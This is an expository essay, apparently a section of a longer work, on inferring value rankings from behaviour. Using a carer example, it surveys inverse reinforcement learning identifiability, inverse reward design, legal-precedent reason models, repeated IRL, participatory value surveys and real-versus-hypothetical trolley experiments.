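*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives a small example of what happens when a method that assumes weights is applied to the choices of someone whose top value dominates. The method starts with a list of norms and uses behaviour to estimate how much each one matters. The norms are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid this place" or "stay here until the bell rings", so a norm can depend on what happened earlier, which a Markovian reward can't.

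The penalty for breaking a norm is the smallest number of time steps you would have to delete from the record for the norm to hold, with later steps counting for less. For example, if an agent spends three steps in a forbidden place, the penalty counts those three steps. The agent's total penalty is a weighted sum of its penalties for each norm, with weights that add up to one.

To learn the weights, the method compares two descriptions of behaviour in each state. One, $\pi_o$, gives equal probability to every action that the demonstrator took there. The other, $\pi_w$, is a softmax policy that favours actions with a low expected cost under the weights $w$. The method measures the gap between them by their relative entropy:

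$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_o(s,a)\,\log\frac{\pi_o(s,a)}{\pi_w(s,a)}$$

The gap is zero when the two policies match and grows as $\pi_w$ assigns less probability to the demonstrator's actions. The method adds up these gaps over the states the demonstrator is expected to visit, discounting later ones, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. It should spend as much time as possible in a good square in the top-left corner and avoid a bad square between it and the start. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. They generated ten short journeys for each of four pairs of weights. They also included two false norms among the candidates, one to avoid the good square and one to stay in the bad square.

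| True weights (good, bad) | What the agent does | Learned weights (good, bad) | Weight on false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | goes straight through the bad square | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | goes around through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | goes around by the far side | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | ignores the good square | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

In the first three cases, the learned weights led to exactly the same behaviour as the true ones, even in squares where the method had no record of the demonstrator acting. The learned weights were sometimes far from the true ones, because a range of weights produces the same route. For example, the agent goes through the centre whenever avoiding the bad square matters between 1.82 and 9.5 times as much as reaching the good one.

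The method is too slow for long lists of norms, since its running time grows exponentially with their number. It also assumes that the length of a violation determines how bad it is, which Kasenberg and Scheutz doubt is true of real moral norms.

The last row of the table is the closest to a priority ordering. The good square is next to the bad one, so an agent that goes there always risks slipping into the bad square. An agent would therefore stay away if it put avoiding the bad square strictly first, or if it gave that goal more than 14 times the weight of reaching the good square. The small-risks objection applies to this grid because even a small chance of slipping is enough to stop the second goal from affecting what the agent does.

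The method gave the good square a weight of zero and *avoiding* it a weight of 0.066, the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect a setting in their softmax policy caused the error. But even a perfect fit couldn't have recovered the demonstrator's weight on the good square, because any small enough weight, including zero, produces the same behaviour.

The differences would show up if the agent moved more reliably. With slips as rare as one in a billion, an agent with the true weights of 0.06 and 0.94 would head for the good square, while an agent with a strict ranking would still stay away. If slips were impossible, both would go there. An agent with the learned weights would not, because it has no reason to want the good square and a slight reason to avoid it.

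## What can be concluded about a value that has never decided a choice?

An observer who sees only ordinary mornings can't tell where the carer ranks safety. A carer who would drop everything to keep the patient safe could make the same choices on those mornings as one who doesn't mind if the patient gets hurt. A program can still predict what the carer will do in a fire, but its prediction will come from its settings and assumptions.

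### Counting the rankings that remain

On the ordinary mornings, the carer chose autonomy (A) over saving time (T), and the options were equally good for safety (S). Now suppose the bathroom floor is wet, and the carer spends five minutes mopping it before the patient goes in. The patient is happy to wait, so only safety and saving time are in conflict.

| What the observer has seen | Rankings that fit |
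|---|---|
| A beats T on ordinary mornings | S>A>T, A>S>T, A>T>S |
| S also beats T on the wet floor | S>A>T, A>S>T |
| S also beats A in the fire | S>A>T |

The wet floor shows that safety doesn't come last. But the two rankings that remain make opposite predictions about the fire.

The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of untested values. If an observer knows the order of seven values, and the options have always tied on three others, then 8 × 9 × 10 = 720 rankings of all ten still fit the observed choices.

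Choices can show how a person ranks a value even if that value has never decided one. In the fire, the carer chose against autonomy, so the observer learned that safety or saving time ranks above it. A thousand choices in which safety was at stake and the carer chose against it would be strong evidence that the carer ranks safety low.

The reason safety is rarely at stake may also be that someone has already taken precautions. For example, the fence around a dementia village removes many of the choices in which staff would otherwise have to put safety first.

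### Flat likelihoods

An observer who fits trade-off weights has the same problem. The safety term cancels on ordinary mornings, so the likelihood (the probability of the observed choices under the model) is the same for every value of $w_S$.

Many fitting programs subtract a penalty for large weights, to avoid reading too much into noise. Such a program might look for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{choices}} \log P(\text{choice}) \;-\; \lambda\,(w_S^2 + w_A^2 + w_T^2)$$

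where $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The weight on safety has no effect on the first part, and any value other than zero makes the second part worse. The program therefore sets $w_S$ to zero.

The carer let the patient dress herself on nine mornings out of ten, which implies that the reward for waiting is about 2.2 higher than the reward for helping if $\alpha = 1$. If safety has no weight, a fire makes no difference to the rewards, so the model still predicts a 90 per cent chance that the carer will wait. If the danger instead lowers the reward for waiting by 4.4, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The two models fit the ordinary mornings equally well.

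Without a penalty, gradient descent leaves any weight that doesn't affect the fit at its starting value. In the cancer simulation, Hüyük and colleagues started every weight at 1. If the patients' white cell counts had never differed, the program would have returned a weight of 1 for them, which would have looked as if it had been learned from the choices.

A Bayesian observer ends up with the same beliefs about safety that they started with, so two observers who have seen the same mornings can make very different predictions about the fire. An observer who thinks the danger could reduce the reward for waiting by anything from 0 to 10, with every amount equally likely, will put the chance of waiting in the fire at about 23 per cent. If the range is only 0 to 1, the figure is about 84 per cent.

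### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, because a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't help determine the weight on safety from ordinary mornings, because that weight has no effect on how far the carer's choices stand out.

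Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open even when the observer has an unlimited amount. They write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever the observer wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

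$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Let $f$ be the carer's choices on ordinary mornings. Not knowing the weight on safety does no harm if $g$ is those same choices, but it does if $g$ includes the choice in the fire.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a person follows the Boltzmann policy, seeing the whole policy determines their reward function except for two kinds of change. One is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ gives each state a number. These additions cancel along a sequence of states and never change which plan is best. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

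The second freedom can hide a concern for safety. Suppose a patient who walks to breakfast alone falls one time in a hundred. One reward function gives 10 points if she arrives and −90 if she falls, an average of 9. Another gives 9 points whether she falls or not. If going with her is worth 5 points, the carer should let her walk alone under both functions, and we could not tell them apart however many breakfasts we observed. Now suppose the floor is wet and she falls one time in five. The first function gives walking alone an average of −10 points, so the carer should go with her. The second still gives it 9, so the carer should still let her walk alone.

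Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. If the two differ in enough places, the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" in the new one. The result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. If they can depend only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears.

### Which gaps would more data close?

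Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from how we write the reward down. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best. Experimental ambiguity comes from seeing a person in too few situations, as with the weight on safety. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can observe someone in any environment needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, though for the carer those environments might have to include a burning building.

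Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reached a similar conclusion for people who choose partly at random in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). An observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes another source of ambiguity, which new situations may not remove. If the observer does see the fire and the carer waits, the carer may rank autonomy above safety, or may rank safety first and have panicked.

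| What the choices leave open | Would more ordinary mornings settle it? | Would new situations settle it? | Does it matter in the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the scale of the reward | no | no | no |
| the weight on safety | no | yes, if the options differ in safety | yes |
| whether a choice was a mistake | no | only with an assumption about mistakes | yes |

### Values or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ plus a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function.

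Three strange explanations each predict the carer's behaviour perfectly in every situation, including the fire. The carer may value exactly the actions they take and always succeed in taking them. The carer may value nothing and act from fixed habit. Or the carer may hate every action they take and always choose the worst one by their own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations are very simple, so we cannot reject them as too contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and a realistic account of someone's values and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the values and the planner in a realistic account produces an opposite account and adds very little to the length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one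 can invent a language that favours the realistic account.

Caution can't fully protect a machine from this problem. Every reward function is compatible with what the machine has seen, and whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss that any course of action could cause.

The observer therefore needs an assumption about values or mistakes that can't be learned from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The counting above assumed that the carer never makes mistakes. The logistic choice model makes the weaker assumption that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake.

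Some explanations of a choice are more reasonable than others, even though inferring values from choices requires assumptions. If a carer freezes in a smoky corridor, hardly anyone would conclude that the carer wanted the patient to burn. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people share the assumptions needed to make such judgments. A program could use these assumptions too, if someone could write them down.

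### How many ranks should a model have?

Even if the record includes the fire, a model may rank too few values to include safety. A LORI user has to decide how many ranked rewards to fit, and Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are usually enough. A value in tenth place matters only when the options tie on all nine values above it. If options tie on each value half the time, that happens in one choice out of 512.

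Hüyük and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent with ten ranked rewards, using 10,000 comparisons. They fitted LORI with one reward, then two, and so on up to ten. Its prediction error fell sharply up to three rewards and more slowly up to seven, then stopped falling. They explain that the last three rewards made less difference than the noise in the data.

This argument covers values that rarely matter because they rank low. Safety ranks first but rarely matters on the carer's mornings, because the options are nearly always equally safe. The simulation didn't test such a case. Hüyük and colleagues drew all ten rewards and their thresholds at random in the same way, so the top reward was no more likely to produce ties than the others.

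Suppose the observer sees a thousand mornings. On 900 the patient wants to dress herself, and the carer lets her. On 99 she doesn't mind, and the carer dresses her to save time. The last is the fire. Here is how two models with room for only two values would do:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Cost of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A>T | 999 | the patient stays in the fire |
| S>A | about 950 | about 12 hours of working time |

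The second model gets about half of the 99 mornings wrong because it has to guess whenever the patient doesn't mind. Each wrong guess wastes fifteen minutes. The first model is clearly more accurate, but its one mistake could kill the patient.

Testing the models on choices that weren't used to fit them would probably not reveal the problem. If the observer set aside a random tenth of the record, the fire would be missing from that tenth nine times out of ten. If the fire were included, it would lower the first model's score by only one percentage point.

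LORI is more flexible than these two models because each of its rewards can combine several values. With two rewards, it could combine safety and autonomy in the first, with a large weight on safety. But this would improve the prediction of only one choice in a thousand, and the model could treat that choice as a mistake instead.

The observer could weight each error by how serious it is, so that the fire outweighed fifty slow mornings. But they would need to know how much worse the carer thinks it is to leave someone in a fire than to lose fifteen minutes, which is what they were hoping to learn. A third rank would help here, but only because the record includes the fire.

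### Inverse reward design

One cautious response is to keep every weight that the evidence allows and act in a way that does reasonably well under all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots whose designers write the reward function by hand. In its example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive through lava the first time it encounters it.

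Their method treats the function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote something that works well in the environment she had in mind. If $w^*$ are the true weights, $\tilde{w}$ the weights she wrote and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde{\phi}}$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ records how much grass, dirt and so on the robot would cross in training if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward she writes. The true weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the likelihood is flat here too. The robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start, instead of settling on zero.

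The robot draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained it on simulated maps without lava, then tested it on maps with 5 per cent lava. It reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate label for each type of ground, and also in a harder version where it received fifty numbers for each square instead of labels. It did worse when a program first classified every square as grass, dirt or target, partly because the program sometimes mistook lava for a target.

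Another test resembles the carer's choice of the lift, where every value favoured the same option. The robot's two sensors always agreed in training, so there was no way to tell from training which one Alice's reward should depend on. On the test maps, one sensor classified some squares as targets while the other classified them as grass. The robot headed for a square that both sensors classified as a target.

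Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found they could approximate their method by treating the behaviour Alice's reward produces as a set of demonstrations, so the same caution can apply to a machine that learns from the carer's choices. Suppose a care robot has learned from ordinary mornings that letting the patient dress herself is worth 2.2 points more than dressing her. It has never encountered smoke, so the weight on staying in smoke could be anything from −10 to 10. Waiting in the smoke while she dresses could then be worth anything from −7.8 to 12.2 points, while taking her out is worth 0 whatever the weight is. The robot takes her out because 0 is better than −7.8, the worst result of waiting.

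The robot would make the right choice without having learned that smoke is dangerous. It would also avoid a pleasant novelty, and might keep the patient out of a newly opened garden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

Caution also depends on having a familiar option to fall back on. If the only way out were a staircase that the robot had never used, both options would have a bad worst case. The choice of a zero point matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared ways of setting it and found that giving the average conditions in training a value of zero worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary by situation.

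*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a version of inverse reward design in which the designer also compares candidate reward functions. This method still can't infer the weight of a feature that was absent from the training environment, so *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one in which the designer keeps answering questions as the robot encounters new environments.

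### Priorities from legal precedents

Another cautious response is to infer only the priorities that past decisions require. Judges in common-law systems do something like this. Earlier decisions constrain them, but a new case often raises considerations that no earlier court compared.

The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* gives a precise account of this constraint. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets it out as follows. Each relevant fact is a *factor* that favours one side. A case $c$ consists of the set of factors $X$ that were present, the side that won, and the court's reason $R$, which is a set of factors favouring the winner. If $U$ is a set of factors favouring the loser and $V$ a set favouring the winner, then

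$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

The court's reason outranks any reason for the losing side in that case. A later decision is permissible if it doesn't reverse a priority that earlier cases established.

Mullins gives the example of an airline that won't let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger, but it is a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The court decides for the airline because of the risk, which establishes that the risk outranks the restraint.

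A second passenger then wants to bring a dog. The dog is also restrained and a risk, but it is an assistance animal. The court can't decide for this passenger on the grounds that the dog is restrained, because the first case settled that point. It can do so on the grounds that the dog is an assistance animal, because no court has compared that factor with the risk. It can also decide for the airline.

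We can treat the carer's ordinary morning as a precedent. The patient's wish to dress herself favoured waiting, saving time favoured helping, and the carer waited because of the patient's wish, so that wish outranks saving time. In the fire, smoke is another reason to help, and no precedent has compared it with her wish. The precedent therefore permits either waiting or helping. The penalised weights predicted with 90 per cent confidence that the carer would wait, whereas the reason model makes no prediction.

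The model relies on courts to state their reasons, which choices alone don't reveal. If the carer says the smoke was the reason for leaving, we can infer that the smoke outranks the patient's wish. An observer who saw only the choice would know that smoke and saving time both favoured leaving, and could infer only that the two together outrank the patient's wish. This is why the choice in the fire left four of the six rankings possible. Horty also describes a *result model*, which fits such an observer better because it ignores stated reasons and uses only the facts and the outcome.

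Stated reasons may also constrain less than they appear to. A later court sometimes decides that an earlier ruling depended on facts that the earlier court didn't mention. Someone could similarly claim that the smoke was enough reason for the carer to leave only because leaving was also quicker. Mullins shows that if courts can reinterpret precedents like this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. He defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a restricted form of overruling and suggesting further limits on it.

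The model can handle a carer whose choices conflict. Suppose the carer dresses the patient on the short-staffed morning. This contradicts the precedent from ordinary mornings if the reason was to save time, but not if the reason was the missing colleague, because that factor was absent on ordinary mornings. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a rule that permits a new decision if it adds no contradictions to those already there, and proves that every new case has at least one permissible decision under this rule. The greedy algorithm, by contrast, stops when no fixed ordering fits.

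Horty's wider theory of reasons also allows conditional orderings. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which applies the theory to learning programs, explains that reasons can set the priority among other reasons. The missing colleague could then be a reason to rank saving time above autonomy.

The reason model does support one inference beyond the decided cases, because it rests on the assumption that adding factors on the same side never weakens a reason. If the patient's wish to dress herself outranks saving time, so does that wish combined with her wish to choose her own clothes. A holist such as Dancy would reject this assumption as a general rule, because one consideration can change whether another counts at all.

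Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed a related model in 2003 that supports wider conclusions from each case. It links every factor to the value it promotes, so a decision between factors also reveals an order between values. If the ordinary morning shows that autonomy outranks saving time, that order is also relevant to whether the carer should let the patient butter her own toast. But if no decided case put safety at stake, this model can't determine where safety ranks either.

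## What further evidence would reveal a hidden priority?

An observer who has seen the carer only on ordinary mornings has four ways to learn where safety ranks. They can watch the carer in other situations, ask for the carer's reasons, infer the ranking from the carer's other values, or ask what the carer would do in a fire.

### Choosing what to watch

After the ordinary mornings, three rankings are still possible: S>A>T, A>S>T and A>T>S. Suppose the patient wants to walk to the breakfast table without her walking frame. The frame is within reach, so handing it to her takes no time, and only safety and autonomy conflict.

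| Next situation | Values in conflict | Rankings left if the carer takes the safer option | Rankings left otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary morning | A and T | – (equally safe) | 3 |
| Wet floor | S and T | 2 | 1 |
| Walking frame | S and A | 1 | 2 |

Any choice the carer makes about the wet floor or the frame rules out at least one ranking. But mopping the floor leaves two rankings that predict different choices in the fire, whereas either choice about the frame leaves only rankings that predict the same one. The best situation to watch is therefore one where the carer's choice leaves only rankings that make the same prediction for the case that matters.

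The frame is a limited test because little is at stake. If the carer insists on the frame, safety ranks above autonomy. If the carer lets her walk without it, autonomy may rank higher, or the risk may be below the carer's threshold. A more dangerous walk would show which explanation is right, but nobody should arrange one. Low-stakes tests can therefore more easily show that a hidden value ranks high than that it ranks low.

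### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies what an observer can learn from one person across many tasks. Each task has a known reward $R$, for example for parking a car. The person also has a private reward $\theta_\star$, which is the same in every task and covers things like health, money and moral principles. A machine that knew only the parking reward might park neatly but box in the cars on either side. The person maximises $\theta_\star + R$, and the observer tries to infer $\theta_\star$.

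If the observer can design the tasks, a binary search quickly finds the person's private rewards. In each state, the person can stay and collect that state's reward or leave for a reference state worth zero. Suppose private rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the person stays when there is no penalty, the private reward is at least 0, and the observer next attaches a penalty of 0.5 to staying. If the person still stays, the reward is at least 0.5, and the next penalty is 0.75. Each demonstration halves the range, so seven are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.01. More states don't require more demonstrations, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state.

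The search relies on the person never making a mistake, since a single one would send it into the wrong half of the range for good. It also needs a limit on how large a private reward can be. A carer who puts safety strictly first would refuse every bonus for leaving the patient in danger, so the search would end at the edge of the range. Because the observer chose that edge, a result there gives only a lower bound on how much the carer values safety.

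Usually the observer can't design the tasks. In the second version of the problem, a machine proposes what to do in each task as it comes up. If the proposal falls short of the best plan by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person objects and demonstrates the right behaviour. The machine keeps a range of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre, and each correction rules out the part of the range on one side of that centre. With $d$ unknown weights, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most

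$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

For three weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 100 mistakes, however many tasks there are. They also prove that no method can avoid all mistakes if the tasks are chosen badly enough.

The guarantee limits how many mistakes the machine makes but not when it makes them. A care robot could choose correctly on a thousand ordinary mornings without learning anything about safety, then make one of the mistakes the guarantee allows during a fire.

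Amin and colleagues also consider an observer who can set any task reward but can't change the environment. If all the available options score the same on some combination of features, the observer never learns the reward for that combination. If we could pay the carer any bonus for speed on ordinary mornings, we would learn exactly how much time the patient's autonomy was worth to the carer, but nothing about safety.

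Amin and colleagues also suggest having the person take over from the exact point where the machine went wrong, which helps with situations that people avoid. If a robot leaves the patient alone at the top of the stairs, a demonstration that starts again from breakfast may show nothing useful, because a careful carer would never let the patient get there.

### Asking for reasons

The second source of evidence is what people say about their choices. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Someone who values online privacy may seldom face a choice about it, but should mention it when it is relevant.

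The study drew on a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices in writing. Annotators identified the values in these explanations, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

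To estimate a ranking from the points alone, the method gives each value $v$ the score

$$U_v = \sum_o VO(v,o)\,c_o$$

where $c_o$ is the number of points the person gave to policy $o$, and $VO(v,o)$ is 1 if the value is relevant to that policy and 0 if it isn't. A value counted as relevant if at least 20 explanations from all participants mentioned it in support of the policy.

Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it scored 100 for everyone and the method always ranked it first or joint first, even though it couldn't affect how anyone divided their points.

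The written reasons can correct this. If an unmentioned value scores higher than one the person gave as a reason for supporting a policy, the method assumes the unmentioned value was irrelevant to that support. It then changes the corresponding 1 to a 0 and recalculates the scores. Ties go to the value the person mentioned.

Suppose a resident gives 70 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 30 to energy storage. Her only explanation is that neighbours should work together to organise their energy.

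| Value | Score from points alone | Score after her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 100 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 70 | 70, and wins the tie |
| Leadership | 70 | 70 |

Cooperation moves to the top, which seems right. But leadership comes second, even though she never mentioned it, because the rule removes points only from values that scored higher than cooperation, and leadership had the same score.

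Liscio, Siebert and colleagues extended the study in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2025). Two evaluators read participants' choices and the reasons they gave, then judged whether each participant ranked one of two values higher or ranked both equally. Where the evaluators agreed, a method combining choices and reasons matched their judgement 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for reasons alone and 27 per cent for choices alone.

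This is weaker evidence for trusting reasons than it seems. The evaluators had read the explanations, so they were likely to agree with a method that relied on them. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The evaluators also agreed with each other on only 45 per cent of the 269 comparisons they both made. The 27 per cent is worse than guessing among three answers, partly because of the problem with cost-effectiveness. The comparisons also came from cases where the methods disagreed. An improved way of estimating values from choices might have done much better.

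Liscio and colleagues also tested a way to choose whom a program should question first. They picked the people whose choices implied a ranking of values most different from the one their reasons implied, then simulated asking them whether the program had understood those reasons. This worked no better than picking at random. The method tended to select people who had written very little and whose reasons left most of their values tied.

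The observer's choice of question also affects whether a hidden value is revealed. A carer explaining their choices on an ordinary morning has no reason to mention safety, because safety made no difference. "What would have made you step in?" is a better question than "Why did you wait?" because an answer such as "if she'd been about to fall" would show that the carer values safety.

### When the stated reason is a rationalisation

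Suppose the carer dresses the patient because the shift is running late, but later explains that the patient might have fallen. If the choice alone had suggested that the carer ranked saving time first, the rule would treat saving time as irrelevant and rank safety higher. Scheffler's idea supports the rule only when the person chose by deliberating about values, and here the explanation came after the choice.

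Liscio and colleagues recognise that choices and reasons can conflict, for instance because people don't always act on their values. They suggest showing people the conflict and letting them revise their choices or add to their reasons. But a carer may repeat their original explanation, either because they believe it or because the real one embarrasses them.

A better check is to find a choice where the stated reason and the suspected one conflict. We would expect a carer who was worried about falls to mop a wet floor even when that makes the shift run later. If the carer mentions safety only when the safe option is also the quick one, we should doubt the explanation.

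### Inferring one value from another

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people's values are more predictable than they look. In its example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if the stranger has never seen one, because we know that the stranger cares about health and that scorpions sting. In the same way, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine will help will want the vaccine.

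De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

In the simplest version, the impact on an outcome $x$ is how much better it is for $x$ to happen than not, multiplied by how much the person thinks $o$ raises the chance of $x$:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big(V(x) - V(\neg x)\big)\big(P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big)$$

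If avoiding flu is worth 50 points to someone, and they think the vaccine raises their chance of avoiding it from 80 to 92 per cent, the vaccine is worth 6 points to them. If they think they are already immune, it is worth nothing to them. An ordinary reward function could assign 6 points to vaccination in both cases, because it doesn't record why the person wants the vaccine.

Evidence from another context could help predict what the carer will do in a fire. Suppose the observer has seen the carer give the patient antibiotics that the patient didn't want, because an infection could have killed her. The carer has then put the patient's survival above her wishes at least once. If the carer knows that smoke also threatens the patient's survival, we can predict that the carer will take her outside, although the observer has never seen a fire.

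The same reasoning makes the fire harder to interpret. We assumed that a carer who ranked autonomy first would wait for the patient to finish her buttons, but that carer may also care about the patient's autonomy on later mornings. If waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of death, and the patient would otherwise dress herself on 500 more mornings, waiting gains one such morning and loses 50 on average. So even a carer who cared only about autonomy would take her outside immediately. To learn whether safety matters to the carer for its own sake, we would need to see how the carer responds to a danger that doesn't threaten the patient's future choices, such as a painful burn that would heal.

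De Font-Reaulx offers no experiment, and the proposal depends on several things an observer may not know, including what the person believes. A carer who ranks safety first may still wait if they mistake smoke for steam from the kitchen. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs, as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless.

The method also can't predict the intrinsic part, $r(o)$, from other values. If safety matters to the carer for its own sake, we need other evidence to learn how much. The formula adds everything up on one scale, an assumption de Font-Reaulx defends by citing research on how the brain computes value. Walasek and Brown deny that people have such a scale. If they are right, knowing that smoke threatens something the carer values would show that safety matters, but might not show whether it matters more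 than autonomy.

### Hypothetical dilemmas

An observer can easily ask a carer what they would do in a fire, without putting anyone at risk. The observer can also describe situations that set any two values against each other, or increase the danger step by step to find the point at which the carer's answer changes. However, people may not do what they say they would.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a version of the trolley problem that used mice. Each of 192 students stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other just one. An experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked. Another 83 students only read a description and said what they would do.

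In the real version, 16 per cent of students did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent in the hypothetical one. Rankings based on the hypothetical answers would therefore have overstated how many people put refusing to cause harm above reducing total harm.

All the students had also answered ten standard dilemmas. Their answers predicted what students said they would do about the mice, but didn't significantly predict what students did when the mice were in front of them. The answers did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt about the real decision, so some students may have felt the pull of a value that didn't determine their choice.

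The experiment had several weaknesses. Only about 30 students left the button alone in the real version, so the experiment could have missed a modest link. On average, students were 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, although most still felt very uncomfortable. The students in the real version answered the standard dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while the others answered the mouse question after finishing them. People may give more consistent answers to similar questions when they are asked together.

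A larger experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, gave 794 people a choice between letting two volunteers receive a real electric shock and giving it to a third volunteer. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". So hypothetical answers are some evidence about real priorities, but not enough to predict one person's choice with confidence.

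Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first choice didn't help predict their second. About two-thirds would still repeat their choice if roughly four in five chose the more popular option each time, regardless of what they had done before.

The switches also show how the setup of a dilemma can hide a value. At the first choice, there was no earlier pain to even out, so this kind of fairness couldn't affect the decision, but it could decide the second choice without any change in the person's ranking. A standard dilemma has no history, so it wouldn't reveal this value. Some participants also raised considerations that the usual interpretation leaves out. One thought that the two people sitting together at least had each other, and another didn't want to be responsible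 for choosing a victim.

### Does asking change the ranking?

Asking the carer about a fire may lead them to rank safety and autonomy for the first time. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. On this view, the carer's answer can be right or wrong about a ranking that already exists. But if Walasek and Brown are right that people sometimes have to decide which value to go by, the carer may have had no ranking before being asked.

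Even when a person has a ranking, asking about it can change it or change how strongly it affects behaviour. Baron and Leshner found that people were less likely to call a value absolute after looking for counterexamples. In Verplanken and Holland's experiments, a reminder of environmental values affected what some people chose. A carer who has just answered questions about fires may notice dangers they would have missed the day before, and an observer might mistake this for a priority that had always guided the carer.

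Neither of the shock experiments can show whether asking people about their priorities changes what they do later, because every participant answered hypothetical dilemmas before making a real choice. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a group of carers how they rank safety and autonomy, then recording which carers in the whole group insist on walking frames over the following month. A difference between the two halves would mean that asking had changed the carers' behaviour. If there were no difference, and the answers predicted who would insist on the frame, the carers probably already had the priority they reported.

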